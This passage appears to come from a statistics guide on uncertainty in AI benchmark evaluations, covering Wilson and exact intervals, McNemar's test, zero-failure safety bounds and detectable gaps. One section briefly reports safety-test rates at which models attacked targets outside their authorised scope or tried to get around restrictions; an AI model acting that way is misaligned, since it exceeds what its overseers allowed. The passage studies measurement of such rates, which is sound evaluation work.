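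With 30 items, replacing 1.96 with the t-distribution's cutoff of 2.05 and using the sample standard deviation raises coverage only from 78.2% to 78.5% at an accuracy of 95%, and doesn't change it at 98%, because the interval still has zero width when a model solves every item. A t-test has the same problem. If a model solves all 30 items and the reference value is 99%, the t-statistic is 0.01 divided by zero, which looks like infinitely strong evidence that the model's accuracy exceeds 99%. But a model whose true accuracy is exactly 99% would solve all 30 items 74% of the time.

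### Intervals that allow for unseen failures

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one. It keeps every p for which the observed p̂ lies within z standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

After a score of 30 out of 30, a candidate accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 points. The observed 100% is 1.8 standard errors away, so 90% stays in the interval. For a candidate of 88%, the distance is just over two standard errors, so 88% drops out. Squaring the inequality and solving for p gives the limits

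[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. The 95% interval excludes an accuracy if a model with that accuracy would have less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the observed result, or less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low. A Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior distribution for the accuracy with the results. With a uniform prior and s successes in n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the 95% interval covers its middle 95%.

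| Method | 29 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The last three methods nearly agree, while the standard interval includes accuracies above 100% and leaves out plausible ones below 90%. On any benchmark with 14 or more items, even one with 10,000, the standard interval extends past 100% whenever the model fails one, two or three items.

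Several recent evaluations use Wilson intervals for this reason. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses them because its task sets are small and many of its measured rates are close to zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in generated text, gives the example of a 180 out of 180 result, where the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100% but the standard interval has no width. After a perfect score on n items, the Wilson lower limit is n/(n + z²), so it approaches 100% only as n grows.

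*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, has 30 responses for each combination of model and condition. In one condition, each of the five behaviours it counted appeared in either all or none of GPT's responses, and the same was true of Gemini's. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 11.4% for behaviours that never appeared and 88.6% to 100% for those that always did. All the responses concern a single scenario, so the study rightly restricts the intervals to variation within that scenario.

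The coverage of Wilson intervals can also fall well below 95% when accuracy is near 100% or 0%. In a simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it was usually within 2.5 points of 95% but fell to 89% with 11 items and an accuracy of 95%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that in large samples it falls to 83.8% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. With 100 items, this happens at an accuracy just above 99.82%, where a single failure puts the interval's upper limit below the true accuracy. The paper's modified interval avoids the worst of these drops by replacing the limit nearest the boundary with one based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

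The exact interval never has less than 95% coverage, but Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative. For up to 40 observations, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval for its simplicity. It adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the standard formula. The 2026 simulation also supports using it, as its coverage never fell below 92.5%. Its upper limit can still exceed 100%, as it does for a score of 29 out of 30.

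### Expected failures matter more than the number of items

The error of a one-sample t-test depends on the skewness divided by √n. Near the ceiling this ratio has a simple form:

(1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)) ≈ −1/√(n(1 − p)).

The quantity under the last root, n(1 − p), is the expected number of failures. A benchmark with 100 items and 95% accuracy therefore has about the same problem as one with 1,000 items and 99.5% accuracy, because each has five expected failures. Near 0% accuracy, the expected number of successes matters in the same way.

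Near 100% accuracy, sample-size rules based on skewness amount to minimum numbers of expected failures. Cochran's rule, n ≥ 25γ², where γ is the skewness, requires about 25, and Hoglund's condition for coarse scores requires up to about 34. For a model with 98% accuracy, these correspond to roughly 1,200 and 1,700 items. Both rules limit only the total error rate of a two-sided test. Keeping the error rate in each tail of a one-sample t-test between 2% and 3% would take roughly 286 expected failures by the first-order formula, or more than 13,000 items at the same accuracy.

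Many textbooks already use expected counts instead of n, but the counts they require are too low. In a sample of 11 popular texts, Brown and colleagues found conditions such as at least 5 or at least 10 expected successes and failures. They calculated that even in very large samples, coverage of the standard interval can drop to 87.0% with five or more expected failures and to 90.5% with ten or more. The Wilson interval's minimums are 93.6% and 93.8%. Another textbook condition was a sample of at least 50 "unless p is very small", which Brown and colleagues call "patently misleading".

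Some texts apply the same conditions to the observed counts, which an evaluator can at least check. Brown and colleagues object that coverage is defined over all possible samples, so a condition that only some of them meet cannot guarantee coverage.

Coverage also does not improve steadily as n grows. For a true accuracy of 99.5%, Brown and colleagues found that the standard interval's coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. As in Dalén's example with 29 and 30 observations, the drop comes from samples with a single rare result, here one failure. About 15% of samples have exactly one failure, and their interval barely includes the true accuracy at 591 items and narrowly misses it at 592. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954.

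Smaller jumps in coverage also occur far from the ceiling. At an accuracy of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 items but 92.8% with 98. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the error in two-sided intervals to these jumps. Skewness can matter more in one-sided intervals.

No cutoff for n could separate good coverage from poor coverage here. Coverage is 95.7% with 30 items at an accuracy of 50%, but only 79.2% with 592 items at 99.5%. The smaller benchmark has 15 expected failures, while the larger one has about three.

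### The Bowyer simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated model evaluations. In each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). For each of the 80,000 sets, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Coverage hardly changed when they repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

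For a single model on independent items, intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy less often than intended at every sample size tested. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Resampling a perfect score produces only perfect scores, so these intervals collapse to a single point too. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues examined published results on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II, and found the same problems there, with some intervals collapsing to a point and others extending past 0% or 100%.

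The 92.5% average depends on drawing the true accuracies from a uniform distribution. Under that distribution, every total from 0 to n is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of evaluations end in a perfect score or a zero. That fraction is half with 3 items, 6.5% with 30 and 2% with 100. Even if all the other intervals at n = 100 had exactly 95% coverage, these collapsed intervals would lower the average to 93.1%, which is about three quarters of the shortfall from 95%. Coverage would be much closer to 95% for a set of models with accuracies near 50%, and worse for one with accuracies near 95%, as the 87.7% in the first table shows.

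The uniform distribution also favours the Bayesian intervals because they assume a uniform prior, and Bayesian intervals have the intended average coverage whenever the prior matches the true distribution. In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues ran a fairer test by drawing accuracies from other distributions, including one centred on 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as items were added, and their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the standard intervals. Results were similar when accuracy was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%.

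Using normal instead of t cutoffs matters less. The t cutoff is more than twice the normal one for three items, but only slightly larger for 30 or 100. In a comparison of two models, t intervals had better coverage than normal intervals. Bowyer and colleagues dismiss this because the t intervals were more than 1 wide in very small samples, and they argue that an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the truth. That is true for one accuracy, but a difference between two accuracies can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the t intervals are more useful than this argument suggests.

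Three further experiments covered comparisons and clusters:

- For two models tested independently, the standard interval for the difference had far too little coverage in small samples. An interval for the odds ratio (one model's odds of success divided by the other's) based on Fisher's exact test always has enough coverage, but 6.5% of these intervals were infinitely wide with 30 items per model.
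- For two models on the same items, they generated correlated results, with an average correlation of 1/3 in the underlying normal variables. The non-Bayesian intervals again fell short in small samples. But when both models had the same true accuracy, the paired standard interval and the paired Bayesian interval had very similar coverage.
- For clustered items, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The simulated clusters were strong, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, closer to Qiu's GSM-Symbolic templates than to the repositories in SWE-bench.

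### What goes wrong when two accuracies are compared

The t-test of whether two models differ is more robust than the confidence interval for the size of the difference. Suppose model A solves 50 of 50 items and model B solves 46 of a different 50. A two-sample t-test gives p = 0.04, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.12. A's perfect score adds nothing to the t-test's standard error, but if both models had a true accuracy of 96%, the t-test would still find a significant difference at the 5% level only 3.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Fisher's test. With groups of equal size, the t-test's false positive rate is acceptable here, and Fisher's test is very conservative.

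Suppose model A's true accuracy is 99% and model B's is 97%, and each attempts 30 separate items. In 30% of such comparisons, both models get a perfect score and the standard interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0. A reader would conclude that the models are equally good, even though the evaluation provides almost no information about which is better. Overall, the interval contains the true difference in only about 70% of comparisons.

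Bowyer and colleagues point to an alternative, Newcombe's 1998 method, which combines the two models' Wilson limits. For two perfect scores on 30 items, it gives an interval of about −11 to +11 points for the difference in accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues note that standard software libraries lack this method, and recommend sampling from the Bayesian distributions of the two accuracies instead. The sampled differences give an interval and the probability that one model is better.

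### The case for normal approximations in large benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands of items, where Miller's recommendation to use standard errors is easiest to defend. They argue against relying on it for smaller benchmarks because the alternatives are just as easy to use, perform no worse when n is large, and don't require the evaluator to judge whether n is large enough. They decline to name a cutoff above which the approximation is reliable because it would depend too much on context.

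A threshold of a few hundred items would be too low near 100% accuracy. Readers could easily infer such a threshold from the paper's full title, which advises against using the central limit theorem with "Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints". With 300 items and a true accuracy of 99%, the standard interval covers the true value only about 80% of the time, because the model is expected to fail only three times.

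Away from the ceiling, the same threshold is too strict. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, ordinary intervals from 40 randomly chosen tasks had the intended 95% coverage. The analysis included only systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, which removed the cases where the approximation is weakest. A system that solves 60% of 40 tasks has 24 successes and 16 failures, and both counts are large enough for the approximation.

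### No failures in a safety test

Safety evaluations meet the same problem at the other end of the scale, where the hoped-for result is zero. If the true rate of harmful outputs is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials, none harmful | One-sided 95% upper limit | Upper end of exact 95% interval | Upper end of Wilson 95% interval |
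|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% |

Thirty trials with no harmful outputs are still consistent with a true rate near 10%. A model that produces harmful outputs in 10% of cases would produce none in 30 trials about 4% of the time. When no harmful outputs are observed, the standard confidence interval is 0% to 0%, however many trials the evaluator ran.

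OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include two rates of zero that differ greatly in strength as evidence. The first comes from a test of whether a model attacks targets outside its authorised scope, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48.2% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Even in only 30 trials, a model with Sol's rate would almost never score zero by chance, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the improvement. How precisely the result pins down Astra's true rate depends on the number of trials, but the table gives only percentages.

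The second zero is on an internal test of whether models try to get around restrictions, where Sol scored 0.29% and Astra 0.00%. A nonzero rate can round to 0.29% only if there were at least 339 trials. If there were about 345, Sol had one incident, and a model with a true rate of 0.29% would have no incidents 37% of the time. We would need more than 1,000 trials without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 0.29%.

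## Two models on the same items: only disagreements carry information

An evaluator who has both models' per-item scores can subtract model B's score from model A's on each item. If each model attempts each item once and every answer is right or wrong, this paired difference is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. An item with a difference of 1 or −1 is a disagreement item, which statisticians call a discordant pair.

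Let b be the number of items that only A solves and c the number that only B solves. A's lead in accuracy is then (b − c)/n. In the ten-item example, b was 3 and c was 1, so A led by 20 percentage points. The models agreed on the other six items, so those items give no evidence about which model is better. They do limit the size of the lead. The same 3–1 split among 1,000 items would give A a lead of only 0.2 percentage points, but the evidence for A over B would be the same.

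Skewness is not the problem here. The probability that only A is right, minus the probability that only B is right, equals the difference between their true accuracies. If the accuracies are equal, differences of 1 and −1 are equally likely and the skewness is exactly zero, even if both models solve 99% of items. (This holds for single attempts. Averages over several attempts can take more values, and equal accuracies no longer guarantee symmetry.)

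Near the ceiling, disagreements are scarce and the results are coarse. If two equally accurate models disagree on a share d of all possible items, their paired differences have a kurtosis of 1/d. When d is 5%, the kurtosis is 20, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

### A 30-item contest

The two AIME papers of a given year contain 30 problems in total. Suppose model A solves all 30 and model B solves 26. There are four disagreement items, all in A's favour, and the mean difference is 4/30, or 13.3 points. Its standard error is 6.3 points, so the t-statistic is

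t = √(4 × 29/26) = 2.11.

The cutoff for 29 degrees of freedom is 2.05 and the p-value is 0.043. By the rule of thirty, the evaluator may use this test and report that A is better.

Counting the disagreements directly gives a weaker result. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so four disagreements would all favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

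### Versions of McNemar's test

The coin-toss calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Its two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at most min(b, c) heads in b + c fair coin tosses, capped at 1. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the exact test with several alternatives.

The chi-squared version replaces the binomial probabilities with a normal curve. It calculates

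z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and compares z with ±1.96, or equivalently z² with a chi-squared distribution. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute value of b − c to bring the result closer to the exact test. The mid-p version starts from the exact two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. For a 4–0 split, that is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

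The table gives the p-values for one-way splits on 30 items.

| Split | t-test | Chi-squared | Chi-squared, corrected | Mid-p | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.248 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 4–0 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5–0 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6–0 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The exact test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, however one-sided they are. The t-test needs only four.

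The first two columns are close because the paired t-statistic is a function of McNemar's z:

t = z√((n − 1)/(n − z²)).

With 30 items, the t-test and the uncorrected chi-squared test give the same result at the 5% level for every possible split. The formula also shows that n has little effect. For a 4–0 split, adding 970 items that both models solve would lower the t-statistic from 2.11 to 2.00 and raise the p-value from 0.043 to 0.045, so A's advantage would still be significant on the basis of four items.

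Some researchers use a threshold to choose between versions of McNemar's test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the corrected chi-squared test from 25 upwards. This threshold is at least based on the number of disagreements instead of items, but it changes little because the corrected test approximates the exact one. For an 18–7 split, the exact p-value is 0.043 and the corrected one 0.046, while the mid-p and uncorrected values are 0.029 and 0.028.

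Repeated attempts do not add independent pairs to McNemar's test either. *KACE* (2026), a paper on adapting the context given to a model, compares methods on 30 AIME problems with several seeds each. It notes that matching the first run of one method with the first run of another is also arbitrary, and its main analysis averages over seeds within each problem. On those averages, the new method beat one rival on six problems and lost on none, a lead of 6.7 points. A permutation test would give p = 2/64, or 0.031, for such a result. The paper still does not treat the lead as established, because it was one of five comparisons and there was no correction for multiple comparisons.

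### A cautious test that overstates this result

If two models are equally accurate, the t-test rarely finds a significant difference when they disagree on only a few items. The next table gives exact false positive rates for 30 items, calculated by summing the binomial probabilities of all splits of the disagreements that are significant under each test.

| Disagreement rate | Expected disagreements | Chance of fewer than four | t-test | Mid-p | Exact |
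|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 12% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3 | 65% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 94% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

All the false positive rates are below 5%, and they fall as disagreements become rarer. Hoglund's formula for smooth data would put the t-test's rate at 4.1% in the last row, so it misses most of the effect of coarse scores. The false positive rate depends far more on the expected number of disagreements than on n. With 1,000 items and a disagreement rate of 0.3%, three disagreements are again expected, and the t-test's false positive rate is 3.0%.

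These low rates are consistent with the claim that the t-test exaggerates the evidence in a 4–0 split, because each rate is an average over all the numbers of disagreements that could have occurred. At a disagreement rate of 10%, about two thirds of contests produce fewer than four disagreements, and the t-test never gives a significant result in those, which pulls the average down. Among contests with exactly four disagreements, it gives a significant result 12.5% of the time when the models are equally accurate. That 12.5% is the relevant rate for an evaluator who has already seen four disagreements, so a p-value of 0.043 understates how easily chance produces a 4–0 split.

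Statisticians disagree about which of the two rates to judge a test by. Fagerland and colleagues use the average. They calculated exact false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios, with 10 to 100 pairs, success probabilities from 0 to 1 and five strengths of association between the paired results.

| Number of pairs | Chi-squared | Mid-p | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 to 60 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
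| 65 to 100 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Highest rate in any scenario | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

The first three rows are averages over the scenarios. The uncorrected chi-squared test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of all scenarios, though never by much, and the mid-p test's never did. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p test, or the chi-squared test for researchers who can accept a rate slightly above 5%. They advise against ever using the exact and corrected tests, because both are so conservative that they miss real differences. In one set of their power calculations, with a true gap of 25 points, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs to reach 80% power, and the mid-p test needed 43.

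This is a good defence of the t-test as a general procedure, since on 30 items it leads to the same conclusions as the chi-squared test, but it is a weaker defence of a particular claim that rests on four items. The mid-p test is a sensible compromise. On 30 items with up to 20 disagreements, it leads to the same conclusion as the t-test at the 5% level for every split except 4–0, which is common among strong models and significant only under the t-test.

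### When the models never disagree

If two models succeed and fail on the same items, every paired difference is zero and so is the standard deviation. The t-statistic is then 0/0, and McNemar's z is also undefined. Fagerland and colleagues set the p-value to 1 here, which is reasonable because the results give no evidence that either model is better. When models disagree on 5% of items on average, 21% of 30-item comparisons will contain no disagreements.

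Strong models can produce this result on larger benchmarks too. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, gave eleven models questions about financial regulation with extracts from official texts. On the 98 items whose extracts contained the full answer, seven models scored 98. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95, so it differed from a perfect model on only three items. An exact test on those three gives a p-value of 0.25, while a paired t-test would give 0.083. A 90% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −6.1 to −1.0 points. It excluded zero, which agrees with the t-test at that level but not with the exact test.

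For two perfect models, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. Hu and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof that the models are equivalent, but 98 agreements are still evidence. The upper limit for safety tests without a harmful output, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also works for disagreements, and Sethi (2026) applies it to them in *Consistency Is Not Correction*. The gap in accuracy cannot exceed the disagreement rate, so the same limit applies to the gap and is 3.0 points for 98 items. The seven perfect models are therefore probably within about 3 points of one another on items of this kind, provided that the items are independent. Hu and colleagues selected the items after an audit in which the auditors could see some models' failures, so this result applies only to items that would survive a similar selection. On 56 items with no supporting text, the accuracies of the same eleven models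 ranged from 34% to 89%.

The n in this formula must count independent units. In one of Sethi's experiments, two ways of running a model in a simulated house matched on all 90 episodes, but these covered only 26 distinct tasks. Using n = 26 gives a limit of 10.9 points, compared with 3.3 if all 90 episodes were independent.

### Intervals when one model really is better

The symmetry that protects the test disappears once the models' true accuracies differ. Suppose model A solves everything that model B solves, plus another 5% of items. The paired differences are then 1 for 5% of items and 0 for the rest, which mirrors the scores of a single model with 95% accuracy. On 30 items, a 95% t interval for the gap therefore has only 78.5% coverage, as it did for that model, mostly because samples with no disagreements give a zero-width interval.

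A zero-width interval at zero contains the true accuracy gap between two models only when that gap is zero. This helps explain why standard intervals did about as well as Bayesian ones in Bowyer and colleagues' paired simulation when the models were equally accurate.

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found poor coverage in both usual intervals for paired data. The large-sample interval can include impossible values, and the interval based on the exact test can be effectively one-sided. Newcombe's better methods use the likelihood of each candidate difference, with the disagreement rate set to the value that best fits the data.

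A simpler correction borrows from the Agresti–Coull interval. The evaluator adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, which increases n by two, and then applies the standard large-sample formula. With no disagreements on 30 items, the interval becomes −8.7 to 8.7 points. For the 4–0 split, it runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points, whereas the t interval runs from 0.4 to 26.2 and just excludes zero. In the example with a true gap of 5 points, coverage rises from 78.5% to more than 99%, so the corrected interval is too cautious there, but it does not overstate the precision of the result.

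### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

The disagreement rate also determines how small a gap an evaluator can hope to find. The variance of a single paired difference is d − δ², where δ is the true gap, and this is close to d when the gap is small. For 80% power at the 5% level, Miller's sample-size formula then gives a smallest detectable gap of about

2.80√(d/n).

Here 2.80 is the sum of the formula's two z values. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this result to two ways of choosing video frames for a model. The two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, split 18 to 17, and the detectable gap was 8.3 points. The methods could therefore still differ by several points despite the near-even split.

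The gap between two models cannot be larger than their disagreement rate d, so the minimum detectable gap, 2.80√(d/n), is possible only if the expected number of disagreements, nd, is at least 7.8. With fewer than about eight expected disagreements, no possible gap is detectable with 80% power, because even a completely one-sided advantage usually produces too few wins. The dashes in the table mark these cases.

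| Items | 2% disagreement | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | – | – | – | – | 28 points |
| 100 | – | – | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 300 | – | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Khan and Kumar K S (2026) use a stricter 1% level, for which the multiplier is 3.42, in *PolyRoute*, a benchmark of customer messages in twelve languages. Pairs of their five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 items, so the formula gives a detectable gap of 3.6 points. The largest gap among these systems is 2.8 points, and Khan and Kumar K S conclude that the benchmark cannot rank them. Since the detectable gap equals the disagreement rate, the benchmark could reliably separate two such systems only if the same one were correct in every disagreement. The paper's table also gives a detectable gap of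 11.6 points for 26 items and 3% disagreement, although two systems that disagree on 3% of items cannot differ by more than 3 points.

Real disagreements usually go both ways, so more of them are needed. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, calculates how one-sided the disagreements must be for the exact test to have 80% power. The expected share favouring one side must be 96% with six disagreements and 87% with twelve. Detecting a 3-to-1 imbalance takes about 30 disagreements. The protocol originally used 30 pairs of prompts to test whether a model refuses some groups more often than others. Its designers raised this to 50 after finding that 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant imbalances.

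Near the ceiling, the weaker model can make too few errors for any improvement to reach significance. Sethi tested methods that replace a model's answer when the model seems unsure. On 60 grade-school mathematics problems, the original answers included only four errors, so a method that left correct answers alone could improve on at most four answers. Even a perfect method would have had an exact p-value of 0.125. Sethi had not checked this before running the experiment, and recommends comparing the number of errors with the number of disagreements the test needs. Even without this cap, 60 problems give little power to detect small improvements. If a method has a true fix rate of 5% and spoils no correct answers, the exact test detects the improvement 8% of the time, compared with 56% for a fix rate of 10% and 90% for 15%.

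The same limit applies to AIME. A model that solves at least 25 of the 30 problems has at most five failures, so no rival can beat it significantly on the exact test, even with a perfect score. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists recent models' scores on 30 AIME problems, and at least 15 of the models solved between 26 and 29. Neither the exact test nor the t-test could find a significant difference between any two of these 15, whichever problems they failed. Their scores differ by at most three problems, and the t-test on 30 items needs a lead of at least four.

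When so few items decide a comparison, errors in the benchmark can strongly affect the result. Hu and colleagues removed 37 of their original 135 items, mostly because the extracts lacked the facts needed for the answer. Of these, 26 were items on which at least one pair of models disagreed. Removing all 37 changed whether the difference was significant in 14 of the 55 possible comparisons. A faulty item that both models fail doesn't affect McNemar's test, but one that they answer differently counts as much as any sound item.

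### Public leaderboards with thousands of items

Large benchmarks provide enough disagreements, but close results can still depend on the choice of test. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) analysed per-item results from two public leaderboards. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items, Gemma-7B scored 82.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 82.0%. Gemma alone solved 295 items and Llama alone solved 249. The chi-squared test and a paired t-test both give p = 0.049, while the exact test gives p = 0.054.

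An evaluator with a strict 5% threshold would declare a winner after one test and a tie after the other, even with over 300 times as many items as the rule of thirty requires. But the two p-values differ by only 0.005 and provide practically the same evidence. The larger concern is that 10,042 items are too few to reliably detect a gap this small. Kotawala calculates that detecting a true gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take about 20,000 items.

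Overlap between the models makes the comparison possible at all. Kotawala writes the variance of a paired difference as

p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the accuracies and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If the HellaSwag scores were uncorrelated, the models would disagree on about 29% of items. With the observed correlation of 0.81, they disagree on 5.4%. Planning tools can mislead evaluators on this point. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number of items is 1,028. Some common calculators return a sample size per group, and multiplying it by 1 − ρ, as a user might, gives only 515.

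Kotawala also checked five tests, including the exact, mid-p and chi-squared tests, on simulated pairs of models with 500 items. All five had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. This is good evidence for the tests at ordinary accuracies, but the simulations covered only 50%, 70% and 90%. Even at 90%, the most strongly correlated models would be expected to disagree on more than 40 of the 500 items. At 99%, which the study did not simulate, two equally accurate models would be expected to disagree on at most ten.

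To judge whether a leaderboard has enough items, Kotawala calls a gap between two models resolved if the benchmark would have 80% power to detect a true gap of the observed size. This requires a z-statistic of at least 2.80, or a p-value of about 0.005 or less, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. Of the 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard, between five models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of up to 2 points, and every gap above 5 points was resolved.

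The second analysis covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 items. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were unresolved. Three of these were not significant at the 5% level either, but the fourth was, with a p-value of 0.008.

The number of unresolved gaps rose to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The models in fourth and fifth place differed by 6.6 points, with 1,871 disagreements in favour of one and 1,076 in favour of the other. If the items were independent, 433 would have been enough to resolve that gap. But the advantage was concentrated in certain subjects, which gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the benchmark contains.

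This correction is uncertain, because 14 clusters are few and the result depends on how they are drawn. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved gaps, and random clusters gave four again. The ordinary test covers only which model would do better on new questions from the same 14 subjects, and 6.6 points is ample evidence for that. The clustered calculation is broader because it also allows for a change of subjects.

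## Graded scores: equal averages with different shapes

If two equally accurate models attempt each item once and every answer is right or wrong, their paired differences are symmetric. Graded scores don't guarantee this symmetry. A rubric may award 19 points out of 20, a judge (often another language model) may rate an answer from 1 to 5, and a programming task may give partial credit for each test passed. Running several attempts per item also produces a graded score, the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. On any of these scales, two models can have the same average even though one has many small losses and the other has a few large ones.

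"No difference" can then mean either equal averages or the exchangeable null. Equal averages only require the paired differences to have a mean of zero. The exchangeable null requires that swapping the two models' scores on any item leave their joint distribution unchanged, which makes the paired differences symmetric around zero. It therefore implies equal averages, but the reverse isn't true, because differences with a mean of zero can be asymmetric.

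The exchangeable null holds when an evaluator compares two runs of the same model, or tries a new prompt that has no effect. It is almost certainly false for two separately trained models, because they fail in different ways even if their averages are equal. A test of whether one model scores higher on average must be valid whenever the averages are equal, even if the exchangeable null is false.

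### Many small losses against a few total failures

Suppose model A scores 1 on 95% of all possible items and 0 on the rest, while model B scores 0.95 on every item. Both average 0.95. The paired difference (A − B) is +0.05 with probability 0.95 and −0.95 with probability 0.05, so its mean is zero and its skewness is −4.1.

The probability that A has no failures in a sample of 30 independent items is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. In that case, all 30 paired differences are exactly 0.05, the standard error is zero, and A seems to have a constant advantage. A single failure would cut the mean difference from 5 points to 1.7, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a t-statistic of 0.5, which is almost no evidence that A is better.

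The table gives exact false positive rates for a two-sided 5% t-test, from binomial probabilities. It counts a constant, nonzero difference as significant.

| Items | A wrongly found better | B wrongly found better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.5% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| 100 | 11.8% | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% |

With 500 items, the total false-positive rate is fairly close to 5%, but more than four fifths of the false positives still favour A. The first-order skewness formula implies that keeping the rate in each tail between 2% and 3% would take about 4,900 items.

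The false positive rate at n = 30 depends on how the software handles zero variance. Python's SciPy library returns an infinite or extremely large t-statistic and a p-value of zero, whereas R's standard t-test function stops with an error. If the evaluator treats that error as "no result", the rate drops to about 0.1%. The difference matters little at n = 100, where samples without failures contribute only 0.6 percentage points of the 12.3% false positive rate.

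The error message is unreliable because it disappears if the scores vary even slightly. Canay's (2021) econometrics lecture *Uniformity of the t-Test* adds a little random noise to a similar example so that no two observations are the same. Here, B's scores could be spread evenly between 0.92 and 0.98. The standard deviation is then above zero, so the software gives no error, but every sample of 30 items in which A has no failures still gives a significant result, typically with a t-statistic of about 16. A permutation test would have the same problem, because its null hypothesis assumes exchangeability.

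### Pass rates, ratings and rubrics

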